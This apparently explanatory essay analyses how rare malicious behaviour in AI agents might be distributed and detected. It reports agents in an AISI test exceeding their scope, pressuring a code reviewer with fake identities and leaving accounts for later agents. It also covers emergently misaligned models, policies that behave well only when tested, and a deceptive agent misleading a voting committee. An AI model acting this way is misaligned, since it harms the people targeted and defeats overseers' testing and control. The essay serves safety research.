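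Errors can also persist when no character is involved. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), models received their instructions in pieces over several turns and often answered too early, guessing at what they hadn't yet been told. On three of the four tasks examined, their first attempts were about as long as answers to complete instructions, and later attempts grew longer. Later attempts may have built on earlier ones, so a wrong guess could persist just because it was already in the text.

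### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-known case of a whole model apparently changing character. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on subjects unrelated to programming. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that someone who secretly writes insecure code is more likely to be malicious in general, so the training raises the weight the model gives to malicious characters.

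*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes versions of OpenAI's o3-mini that were rewarded for insecure code or incorrect advice and sometimes took on a "bad boy" persona or called themselves "AntiGPT" in their written reasoning. Models rewarded for incorrect advice mentioned such personas on substantially more prompts than models rewarded for correct advice. Once such a name is in the reasoning, it is part of the text that shapes the answer, much like a record of a policy drawn at the start.

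Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of harmful data and asked each resulting model 350 questions. Another model rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and scores above 3 counted as harmful. The share of questions that drew a harmful answer at least once in ten runs was 65% for the model trained on insecure code and between 87% and 93% for those trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice. It was 92% and 97% for the models trained on legal and security data. For every model, the share of questions that drew a harmful answer in a single run was lower.

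The same question can therefore get a harmless answer in one run and a harmful one in the next. If the model trained on insecure code were equally likely to give a harmful answer to every question, a 10% chance per answer would be enough for about 65% of questions to get at least one harmful answer in ten runs. If the chance varied between questions, the average would have to be higher to reach 65%. Because the runs were independent, a model that became malicious for one conversation in ten would produce the same results as one that slipped at random in one reply in ten.

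Another part of the study bears more directly on the character account. Weckauff and colleagues showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system in 150 trials and asked which it resembled more. The models trained on financial, medical and sports advice chose the misaligned system in 96% to 100% of trials. The other three models always chose the aligned one, even though they also gave harmful answers.

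If each run of the insecure-code model drew one character that determined both its behaviour and its self-description, and that character had at least a 10% chance of being malicious, the chance that all 150 self-descriptions would be aligned is less than one in a million. At least one of these assumptions must therefore be wrong. Asking the model about its nature may make the aligned character more likely, or a single character may not determine both harmful behaviour and self-description. A preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity supports the second explanation, because the models appeared to encode the two almost independently.

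*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that when models fine-tuned on harmful data filled in questionnaires in a given role, they chose extreme ratings more often, and their answers varied more when they repeated the same question in the same role. The paper proposes that such training can damage a model's ability to keep characters apart. A model damaged in this way would probably be bad at carrying out a long plan, though the questionnaires didn't test that.

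Emergent misalignment may also be less stable than it first appeared. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure it almost at once, but largely because of the length of the training answers. When the researchers evened out the lengths, models again cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. A study of clustering would have to check for such superficial causes, since a model that has learned to imitate the length or format of its previous reply would also produce runs of similar answers.

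Data from more ordinary conversations are no more decisive. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 969 opening messages for socially harmful behaviour such as flattery or claiming human experiences, with an average of 3.2 checks per message. Grok-4.7 failed 13.8% of the checks and had at least one failure on 32.2% of the messages. If its failures were independent and equally likely on every check, up to 38% of messages would have had one. The failures therefore cluster slightly within messages, but this could be simply because some messages are harder than others, or because some have more checks.

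They also tested longer conversations and found higher violation rates. But they chose conversations in which ChatGPT's first reply was acceptable and a later one wasn't, so some increase was likely. They cite earlier research in which most human-like behaviours first appeared after several turns. That finding fits gradual drift or a late switch better than a character fixed at the start and visible from the first reply.

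### Nineteen actions in ten runs

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) came across harmful behaviour by agents working on long tasks. It was testing whether seven models could break into simulated computer networks, with internet access on and the developers' cyber safeguards off. In ten of the 122 runs counted in AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the code's reviewer, who refused it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

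| | Runs | Unsanctioned actions | Runs with at least one | Expected if actions were scattered at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 17 | 9 | 14.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All runs together | 122 | 19 | 10 | 17.7 |

The last column assumes that each action is equally likely to fall in any run of the same group. For k actions and n runs, the expected number of affected runs is

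$$n\left[1-\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k\right].$$

If the actions had fallen at random among all the runs, they would have occurred in almost 18 runs on average, instead of ten. Part of that gap comes from pooling models that behave very differently, but it remains within Mythos 5 alone. If its 17 actions had fallen at random among its 43 runs, there would have been about a one in 3,000 chance that they occurred in nine runs or fewer.

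This rules out a step mixture with the same rate of harm in every Mythos run. It gives little support to the idea that a malicious policy was drawn at the start, because AISI's account contains simpler explanations. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its scope. Those runs may have had a higher rate of harm from the beginning. AISI adds that the mistake doesn't explain all of the misbehavior, since agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

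The actions were also connected. Most came from one agent's sustained effort, in which creating a false identity and then using it would be successive steps of one plan. Counting them as 17 separate events overstates the evidence. The runs were not independent either, because one agent left accounts and instructions on a public site, and later agents found and used them. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* also mentions this reuse and gives the same split between the models.

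AISI's explanation is that the agents were trying to complete the task. An agent that has a difficult goal and tolerates bad methods will do harm several times in a row when a bad method looks promising, and none when an acceptable method works. Its harmful actions then cluster within episodes, as they would if a malicious policy were sometimes drawn for a whole episode, even though no malicious policy is involved. Harms that take several steps are equally dangerous in both cases.

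### Errors that follow no plan

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, come to a different view of how models fail. They asked whether a model's errors look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like confusion. To find out, they gave a model the same problem at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias is what the model gets wrong consistently, and variance is how much its results differ between attempts. The measure of incoherence is the share of the error due to variance. It is 0 if the model always fails in the same way and 1 if its errors have no consistent direction.

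Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. In all settings, errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer attempts usually come from harder problems, so they also compared attempts at the same problem. Attempts with more reasoning or more actions than the median were more incoherent, although they succeeded about as often. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more coherent and sometimes less.

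They therefore predict that advanced systems will more often cause something like industrial accidents than consistently pursue a misaligned goal. They note that their tasks had clear targets and worry that consistent errors could dominate where developers reward the wrong thing. The models they tested are also from 2025 or earlier.

The larger problem for choosing between the two mixtures is that the variance is measured between separate attempts. Suppose we score the assistant from the opening case on each of its 100 actions, as Hägele and colleagues scored each unit test of a program. The chance of harm is 1% at every step, so the squared bias is 0.0001 and the variance is 0.0099. Variance therefore makes up 99% of the error for both mixtures. If we instead scored the share of harmful actions in the whole task, variance would make up 99% of the error for the episode mixture and 50% for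 the step mixture. By that second measure, an assistant that pursues harm single-mindedly in one task out of a hundred counts as more incoherent than one that acts harmfully at random steps.

A high score on this measure is thus compatible with a malicious policy that has a small weight. The results are evidence against the assistant having the same wrong goal in every run. They also show how much a model's failures can depend on chance. When asked how it would respond to being disconnected, Claude Sonnet 4 gave a different answer in nearly every sample, whereas two fixed policies would presumably have produced two recognizable kinds of answer.

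Hägele and colleagues suggest that variance builds up over a run unless something corrects it. A mistake changes the files or the argument the model works with next, so even independent mistakes can lead to very different outcomes. Errors compound similarly in imitation learning, and in both cases this can make failures cluster even if no single policy was drawn for the whole run.

### Why would failure be all-or-nothing?

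One of Christiano's readers raised an objection of this kind to his picture of an agent with a small chance of being malicious. The reader asked how an agent's motives could fail completely and yet independently of the input. A failure would more naturally arise in response to something the agent had read, and then some inputs should cause it almost every time. If the agent only ever saw inputs too small and simple to corrupt it, the reader argued, it would never fail, so there would be no chance of failure to reduce.

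The fine-tuned models of Weckauff and colleagues sometimes gave a harmful answer and sometimes a harmless one to the same question. Because a model samples its answers, its chance of failing on a fixed input can be between 0 and 1. A few early tokens can commit the model to one kind of answer, and the rest follows from them. Failure may then look all-or-nothing even though the model made no one overall decision to be malicious.

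The other half of the objection still holds, and the mixture account strengthens it. If Wolf and colleagues are right, the weight of the ill-behaved part depends heavily on the text the model has read, and some texts bring it close to 1. A failure rate of 1% in ordinary use is then an average over contexts, and the rate may be far higher in some of them. Christiano's assumption of a chance ε of failure on every input would be true of such a model only by accident, so anyone estimating ε would have to say which inputs the estimate covers.

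### An experiment with saved conversations

Researchers could separate these explanations by continuing the same conversation many times. They would choose a set of tasks, run the model several times on each, save every conversation at the halfway point, and then continue each saved text repeatedly with fresh randomness. Let Y be the number of harmful actions in the second half. For a given task, the variance of Y splits into two parts:

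$$\mathrm{Var}(Y)=\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\text{first half}]\big)+\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid\text{first half})\big].$$

The first term measures how much the harm that follows differs between saved conversations. The second measures how much it differs between continuations of the same saved conversation. With several tasks, a third term measures differences between tasks.

For tasks of 100 steps saved after 50, and an average of 1% harmful actions, the predictions are:

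| Source of the harm | Variance of Y | Between tasks | Between saved conversations on one task | Between continuations of one text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger present in 1% of tasks | 24.75 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| One draw at the start, visible in the text | 24.75 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| One draw just after the halfway point | 24.75 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| A fresh draw at every step | 0.495 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

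The size of the variance matters as much as its source. A late draw and a fresh draw at every step both put all the variance between continuations, but the late draw makes it 50 times as large. Real models would probably have some of the variance in every column.

With a malicious weight of 1%, the experiment would require many saved conversations, since most would contain no harm. Emergently misaligned models are an easier place to start, because they do harm often enough to measure. Researchers should fix the user's messages in advance, so that the user's reaction to one harmful reply doesn't provoke the next. The messages should also deal with unrelated subjects, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of a single subject for a trait of the model.

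If harm turned out to depend on the saved text, researchers could edit the text to find out why. They could replace a harmful reply with a harmless one and continue from there. If later harm became much rarer, the model's own harmful reply had been prompting it. If not, the cause would be the task or something else in the text. They could also keep the harmful reply but present it as a quotation from another source. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* suggests that this would weaken its effect, at least in susceptible models.

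If an agent has access to the outside world, the researchers would have to restore its files, accounts and network to their saved state before each continuation. In AISI's test, agents could leave things on the live internet, and some later runs began with what earlier agents had left there.

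## How much testing would reveal a rare malicious policy?

If a malicious policy has a weight of 1% and does visible harm whenever an agent draws it, 299 clean tests rule it out with 95% confidence, provided that each test includes a fresh draw. An assistant that draws at every step makes that many draws in three 100-step tasks, while one that draws once per task needs 299 tasks. If the draw happened during training, testing the same model again never produces a second draw.

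The figure of 299 comes from asking how often a tester would see nothing wrong. With a malicious weight of ε, n independent draws are all benign with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.01, this probability must be no more than 5%:

$$0.99^n\le 0.05,\qquad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1.$$

Since ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and ln(1 − ε) ≈ −ε for small ε, n clean draws exclude any weight above about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives 300 draws here. Rarer policies take proportionally more tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives 2,995 for a rate of 0.1% and 29,956 for a rate of 0.01%.

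The 95% describes how reliable the test is, not the probability that the weight is below 1%. If the weight is exactly 1%, 299 draws will all be clean about one time in 20. The figure of 299 also applies only if every draw is clean. With one malicious draw, it takes 473 draws to exclude a weight of 1%, though a developer who saw it would presumably investigate before running more tests.

### What counts as one test

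| When the draw happens | Draws in one task of 100 steps | Clean tests that exclude a 1% weight |
|---|---|---|
| At every step | 100 | 3 tasks |
| At the start of each task | 1 | 299 tasks |
| During training | The same one in every task | 299 separately trained models |

Suppose a tester runs three tasks of 100 steps each and finds no harm. An assistant that draws a policy at every step, with a 1% weight on the malicious one, would produce this record only 4.9% of the time. With the same weight, the figure is 97% if the assistant draws once per task and 99% if it drew once during training. For an assistant that draws once per task, three clean tasks exclude only malicious weights above 63%, at 95% confidence.

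*CORE-RL* (2026) certifies policies trained by reinforcement learning and counts each whole episode as one trial. After N episodes without a failure, the failure probability is at most 1 − δ^(1/N), with confidence 1 − δ. About 45 such episodes are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. Kaur applies the same principle to experts who try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and carrying nothing over.

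Evaluators sometimes test the stages of a long, dangerous task separately, starting the agent from a prepared state at each stage. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the agent fails every test, what evaluators can conclude about many later attempts depends on how much progress it loses with each failure. Suppose a task has four stages and the agent failed each one ten times out of ten. If every failure sends it back to the beginning, evaluators can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the task stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts at single stages. If it keeps its progress, the limit is ten attempts.

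These limits assume that the agent's chance of success at each stage stays below the tested value whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a counterexample in which a hidden coin, tossed once per campaign of attempts, decides whether the agent succeeds at every stage or at none. If the chance of success is r, testing each of two stages from a fresh start will find a success rate of r. Multiplying the two rates gives r², but the true chance of completing both stages is r. For r = 1%, the evaluators would estimate one in 10,000 instead of one in 100. A malicious policy drawn once per task works like this coin.

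### Effective sample size

An agent's harmful actions may be partly correlated, which puts it between the step mixture and the episode mixture. Suppose a tester runs N tasks of T steps each. Let ρ be the correlation between the outcomes of any two steps of one task, written c in the earlier variance formula. By that formula, correlation multiplies the variance by 1 + (T − 1)ρ, so the tester's NT steps measure the rate of harmful actions only as precisely as

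$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{NT}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

independent steps would. This number is called the effective sample size.

| Correlation ρ | Effective sample size of 3 tasks | Effective sample size of 300 tasks | Tasks needed to reach 299 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 30,000 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 2,752 | 33 |
| 1 | 3 | 300 | 299 |

Longer tasks don't help much once the steps within a task are correlated. As T grows, the contribution of one task approaches that of 1/ρ independent steps, which is only ten steps when the correlation is 0.1.

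The formula is exact for the variance but only approximate for the chance of a clean record, as Kaur warns. Take two agents, both with an average harm rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.1. The first agent's harm rate varies smoothly from task to task, following a beta distribution, and 14 clean tasks are enough to exclude it with 95% confidence. The second does harm at 10.9% of steps in 9.2% of its tasks and never in the others, and excluding it with the same confidence takes 32 clean tasks. The table gives 33, which is one more than the second agent requires and more than twice what the first requires.

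A tester also can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because the record contains no harmful actions whose timing she could compare. She could estimate ρ from more common errors, but a malicious policy may not follow their pattern. Without better evidence, it is safer to set ρ to 1 and count tasks.

### Error bars in practice

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of correction for ordinary tests of language models, which often ask several questions about the same passage. Its clustered standard errors add up how far the scores within each group vary together. If the scores in a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation. On DROP, a reading test, the clustered error for an Anthropic model was about three times the unclustered one, so the test gave about as much information as one with a ninth as many independent questions. On two other tests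 the ratios were 1.1 and 1.9.

According to *evalci* (2026), a software library that implements such corrections, the statistics are decades old and the remaining obstacle is the lack of a standard tool. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur, who works at a security vendor's research lab, found only one result reported with exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None of the results included the information about correlation needed to interpret them.

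Anthropic's report on Claude 2 illustrates the difficulty. According to the report, the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the report doesn't give the total number of harmful ones. On one of the four prompts, about half the responses were affected. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts are risky, but not how often a user would receive a harmful response.

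Sampling settings also affect what testing reveals. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that models sometimes refuse a request and sometimes comply with it, and that judging each prompt by a single response misclassifies 7.6% of prompts. Decisions flipped less often at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, than at temperature 1. Miller advises evaluators not to lower the temperature just to get steadier scores, because this changes the behaviour they are measuring. Lowering it could hide a rare malicious policy completely. If the policy's first token has a probability of 1%, a model at temperature 0 will never choose it, so every test would be clean even though the model would follow the policy in one conversation in a hundred at temperature 1.

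### Forecasting from a small test

Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to use fewer tests by getting more information from each query. They estimate the probability that a query produces a harmful response, which may be tiny but not zero, rather than recording whether one response is harmful. They then extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

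The extrapolation relies on a regularity in the tail. If Q(n) is the probability that only one query in n exceeds, then

$$-\ln Q(n)\approx C\,n^{-\beta},$$

with constants C and β fitted to the test queries. Suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, and it keeps shrinking by a third with every tenfold increase. The forecast is then 0.2% for 10,000 queries and 1.7% for 100,000, although nobody has yet seen a harmful response.

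Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models from 2024. Their forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Forecasts for the riskiest single query were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. They also found that the total risk can be high even when each query's risk is low. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 63%.

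The forecasts assume that deployment brings the same kinds of queries as the test, only more of them. The largest simulated deployments were about a thousand times the size of the test. The method is also designed for harm that depends on the input. If a malicious policy has the same 1% weight on every query, the riskiest query is no worse than the average one, so there is no tail to extrapolate.

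Newer methods estimate the small probabilities directly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, then weights each harmful response by how much less likely it is under the original. If the unsafe version produces harm 10% of the time, and each harmful response is 10,000 times less likely under the original model, the original's rate is one in 100,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort to partial responses that seem more likely to end in harm. This should work well if a malicious turn develops gradually, but much less well if the earlier text contains no sign of it. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes forecasting and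 direct estimation as complementary, with forecasting better suited to predicting when failures will appear at scale.

### One draw for a million conversations

All of these methods start from one trained model and treat its responses as separate draws. But a single draw of the policy might determine everything the model does in deployment. Suppose an assistant will hold a million conversations and the malicious policy again has a weight of 1%.

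| | One draw per conversation | One draw for the deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of malicious conversations | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Standard deviation | about 100 | about 99,500 |
| Chance of none | practically zero | 99% |
| Chance of more than 11,000 | practically zero | 1% |
| Chance of a million | practically zero | 1% |

If an assistant draws a policy once per conversation, its operator can plan for about 10,000 malicious conversations, for instance by setting aside money for compensation. If it draws once per deployment, the operator will probably have no trouble, but a malicious draw would make every copy of the assistant malicious at once, including any that were supposed to check the others. A harm that requires 50,000 malicious conversations has a 1% chance of happening with one draw per deployment and almost no chance with one draw per conversation.

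If the malicious policy is overt, though, a deployment is easier to protect when one draw governs all of it. The operator can begin with 100 conversations and stop if they are bad. She then faces a 1% chance of 100 bad conversations, so the expected number falls from 10,000 to one. With a draw per conversation, the same trial has a 63% chance of including at least one malicious conversation. Stopping then prevents the rest, but the operator gives up an assistant that works 99% of the time. If the trial is clean, she goes ahead and can still expect almost 10,000 bad conversations.

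Real deployments may fall between these extremes, because copies of a model may not all act alike. In AISI's test, for example, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

### Freezing a model and testing it for longer

Developers can test a model before its first real conversation. In the 2018 discussion of Christiano's agenda, a reader worried about a guarantee that covered only most of the models produced during training. If "most" meant 99%, the model could still be malign at one training step in a hundred. Christiano replied that developers can freeze a model once it seems acceptable and then keep certifying it for much longer. He had in mind using another AI system to search for inputs that make the model misbehave, which could reveal more than the same number of random tests.

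Freezing stops the model from changing, so every further test concerns the model that will be deployed. How much the tests reveal depends on how the malicious model behaves in them. Suppose 1% of training runs produce a malicious model, and that such a model does harm in a fraction q of test tasks. After n clean tasks, the probability that the frozen model is malicious is

$$\frac{0.01\,(1-q)^n}{0.01\,(1-q)^n+0.99}.$$

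If q is 100%, a single clean task rules out the malicious model. If q is 1%, 299 clean tasks reduce the probability that the model is malicious from 1% to 0.05%. If q is 0.01%, they reduce it only to 0.97%, and if q is 0, it stays at 1% however long the tests last. This approach therefore can't detect a policy that always behaves well when tested, like the component that waits. A policy can do this by recognizing tests, or by misbehaving only in response to something that never occurs in them.

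Adding other kinds of tests may not help. Kaur points out that if a model makes a single decision about how to behave when it believes it is being tested, all the tests together can reveal no more than that decision does. A developer can check her tests by running them on a model she knows is dangerous. But if that model doesn't hide its behaviour, the check will overstate how well the tests would work on one that does.

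The test results also apply only to the exact version tested. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found substantially more harmful behaviour after fine-tuning in every case it examined. A company that tests a model for months and then fine-tunes it for a customer therefore needs to test it again.

### How much training runs differ

That study also repeated the same fine-tuning five times with different random seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82.

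In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found larger differences for emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, using two seeds for each. Two models became clearly misaligned with both seeds, and three with only one. Some of the disagreement between seeds is a matter of degree. With one seed, Llama 3.1 70B scored 2.06 points worse on a ten-point scale than a version trained on secure code. With the other, it scored 0.99 points worse, which was too little to count as significant.

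The seed also affected when the problem appeared. The largest Qwen3 model tested was still acceptable after 24 of 40 training steps in one run, but only until step 12 in the other. A developer who chose to stop at step 24 based on the first run would have stopped the second too late.

Pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text, also adds variation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) used 25 pretraining datasets, with three models per dataset that differed only in their pretraining seed. They gave every model the same safety training twice, with different seeds, and tested the resulting 150 models on 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. They sampled 20 responses per prompt from each model to measure its failure rate on that prompt.

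| What two models have in common | Average correlation of their failure rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Which jailbreaks work on a model depends far more on the pretraining run than on the data. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same for both models in 67% of pairs that shared a pretraining run, but in only 27% of pairs that shared just the data. A tester who found and fixed the worst attack on one model could easily miss the worst attack on its replacement.

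The data accounted for about 49% of the variance in how often models failed, the pretraining run for 32% and the seed of the safety training for 19%, though all three estimates are very uncertain. The models were also small, with at most a billion parameters. The automatic judge missed many refusals, but human ratings of four models showed a similar gap between models that shared a run and models that didn't.

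These studies show that safety varies between runs, but we can't tell from them how often training would produce a thoroughly malicious model. Five clean runs exclude only probabilities above 45%, and even 75 clean runs of a single recipe would exclude only those above 3.9%. Chang and colleagues cite a project that used about 15,000 GPU-hours to train each of its seven-billion-parameter models. At that rate, 299 runs would take about 4.5 million GPU-hours, and the largest models need far more compute per run.

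Reusing a seed doesn't reproduce a tested model either. Chang and colleagues trained one of their models twice more from its original seed, with the same starting weights and the same order of data. After safety training, the correlation between models from these repeated runs was 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for different seeds on that dataset than to the 0.985 for a shared run. Small irregularities in the graphics chips' calculations were apparently enough to change the course of training. A developer who loses the weights of a thoroughly tested model can't recover it by repeating the training, and would have to test the new model from the beginning.

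## Can a vote among independently drawn policies outweigh a malicious one?

A vote can outweigh a malicious policy if each voter comes from a separate draw and the benign voters can recognize a good proposal. If each draw has a 1% chance of being malicious, three separate draws produce a malicious majority only 0.03% of the time. But copies of one trained model don't count as separate draws, and in a recent experiment one deceptive member kept most groups of language models from reaching the right answer.

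### One decision, three agents

Christiano proposed the vote in 2016 as his method for reliability amplification. To make a single decision, the developer draws three agents from the distribution and lets them talk. Each agent then proposes an action. The agents hold an approval vote, in which each can vote for any number of the proposals, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

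| Malicious members | Probability for ε = 0.01 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.03% | An acceptable action |
| One | 2.94% | Depends on the vote |
| Two or three | 0.0298% | The malicious members can win |

The last probability is 3ε²(1 − ε) + ε³, or 3ε² − 2ε³. When ε is 1%, this is about 1/34 of the risk from a single agent, and Christiano thought it small enough to ignore.

Whether the vote is worth holding depends on the middle row. If the group simply picked a proposal at random, a lone malicious member would win a third of the time, and the overall risk would be 1% again. Christiano hoped that benign agents could do better than chance at recognizing one another, or at recognizing good actions. If a lone malicious member gets its way with probability w, the committee fails with probability

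$$3\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^2\,w+3\varepsilon^2-2\varepsilon^3.$$

If a committee has three independently drawn policies, each with a 1% chance of being malicious, two or more malicious members will be drawn 0.0298% of the time. Assuming they always win the vote, and a lone malicious member wins with probability w, the overall chance of a malicious win is 0.32% for w = 10% and 0.06% for w = 1%. It is 0.0298% only if a lone malicious member never wins.

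Suppose the malicious member approves only its own proposal, while the two benign members approve each other's proposals and their own. Each benign proposal then gets two votes, and the malicious one gets one. If the malicious member persuades one benign member to approve its proposal, all three proposals tie, and the malicious one wins a third of the time. If it persuades both, its proposal wins by three votes to two.

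Language models may be too agreeable for this voting rule. In *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025), three Llama 3 agents with different expert roles discussed test questions and then decided by one of seven rules. Under approval voting, they reached no decision in 59% of cases because they often approved every answer. A tie among benign agents does little harm, but a malicious agent that approved only its own answer would break the tie and win.

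The agents were better at spotting bad answers when asked to check a final solution. They challenged 75% of the wrong answers that the researchers had planted and 99% of the irrelevant ones. They were less likely to challenge a solution if they had also read the discussion that led to it.

### What one malicious member can do

Larger committees make a malicious majority much rarer, but they are more likely to include a malicious member.

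| Committee size | Malicious majority | At least one malicious member |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 0.0298% | 2.97% |
| 5 | 0.00099% | 4.90% |
| 9 | 0.0000012% | 8.65% |

A committee of n therefore improves on a single agent only if a lone malicious member wins less than about one time in n.

A malicious member whose own proposal always loses can still do damage by breaking ties between the two benign proposals. Suppose each benign proposal has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that the benign members can't see. Breaking ties at random would select a flawed proposal 2% of the time. A malicious member that can see the flaws will pick a flawed proposal whenever there is one, which raises the rate to nearly 4%.

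For this reason Christiano required the agents to have roughly equal abilities. If the malicious agent is no smarter than the others, they can offset its influence by favoring the better of their own two proposals. If it is much smarter, it can foresee failures that the others can't. In his extreme case, two friendly humans share a committee with a malicious superintelligence, which would probably dominate the discussion.

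*When Truth Is Distributed* (Yan, Yue et al., 2026) measured the effect of one deceiver among five copies of a model. Each group used GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro or Grok 4.5. Each agent saw part of a story in which people moved an object, and the group had to work out where it ended up. Together the agents had enough information to answer, but hardly any could do so alone. They exchanged testimony, held three rounds of discussion and voted. In half of the runs, an agent that had seen the last move lied about it.

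At least three of the other four agents chose the true location in 72.5% of 360 runs when everyone was honest, but in only 14.2% with a deceiver. About half of the failures with a deceiver were majorities for the false location, and the rest ended without a consensus. Honest agents adopted the false testimony more readily than the true version, and they kept repeating it after the deceiver had left. Adding observers with no evidence of their own made false majorities rarer but didn't help the group find the true location.

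If a lone malicious member won as often as this deceiver did, in roughly 43% of runs, a committee of five would fail about twice as often as a single agent. The honest agents had a harder task in this experiment than they would in Christiano's procedure, because the deceiver had evidence that they lacked. In his procedure, all members see the same input and can check one another's claims against it. But these agents only had to recognize a lie about an object's location, which should be easier than recognizing a subtly harmful plan.

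### Keeping up with the loss of reliability

Christiano needed the vote because building a strong agent from many calls to a weaker one multiplies the failure rate. A developer would repeat this construction many times, so voting has to reduce the failure rate by more than the calls increase it.

Suppose each round has ten calls, followed by a vote among three copies of the resulting agent. Any one of the calls can spoil the result, and a lone malicious copy never wins the vote.

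| | Starting from 1% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| After ten calls | 9.6% | 1.0% |
| After a vote | 2.6% | 0.030% |
| After ten more calls | 22.9% | 0.29% |
| After another vote | 13.3% | 0.0026% |

The threshold is a starting failure rate of about 0.35%. Christiano argues generally that a vote that reduces the failure rate from ε to something like ε² will more than offset multiplying that rate by any fixed factor, if ε is small enough.

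He called this the best case. If a lone malicious member wins 10% of the time, a vote divides a small failure rate by only about 3.3, while ten calls multiply it by ten. Each round then triples the failure rate, however low it was at the start. The developer could hold more votes per round, but voting also makes the agent less capable, because its members spend time checking one another. Suppose a vote divides the failure rate by R and lowers capability by Δ, while a round of calls multiplies the failure rate by R′ and raises capability by Δ′. The agent can become both more capable and more reliable only if

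$$\frac{\Delta'}{\log R'}>\frac{\Delta}{\log R}.$$

With R = 3.3 and R′ = 10, ten calls would have to add about twice as much capability as one vote takes away. Christiano thought it plausible, but far from certain, that some construction would meet his condition.

### A plan that only one member knows

The procedure can be extended to a sequence of actions by holding a new vote at every step, but Christiano saw that this fails if good work depends on a private plan. Suppose three benign agents have to reorganize a company's database. One proposes creating a new table, another renaming a column, and the third exporting the customer records. All three actions are sensible, but each starts a different plan.

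Once the group picks the new table, only the agent that proposed it knows what should come next. The other two can't tell whether its later proposals follow from its plan, so the group has in effect committed to one agent. If a malicious agent's opening move looks as reasonable as a benign agent's, the group will commit to a malicious agent 1% of the time, the same rate as with a single draw and no vote.

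Christiano's solution requires the agents to develop a shared version of the plan. For any private state one agent could create, such as notes, intentions or a picture of the finished database, the group must be able to create a shared state that serves the same purpose. The others can then carry on if one member fails. It would also be enough for any two members to share such a state, if the third could judge between them when one later failed. Christiano didn't show that agents can do this, and some useful plans may be hard to put into a form that others can follow.

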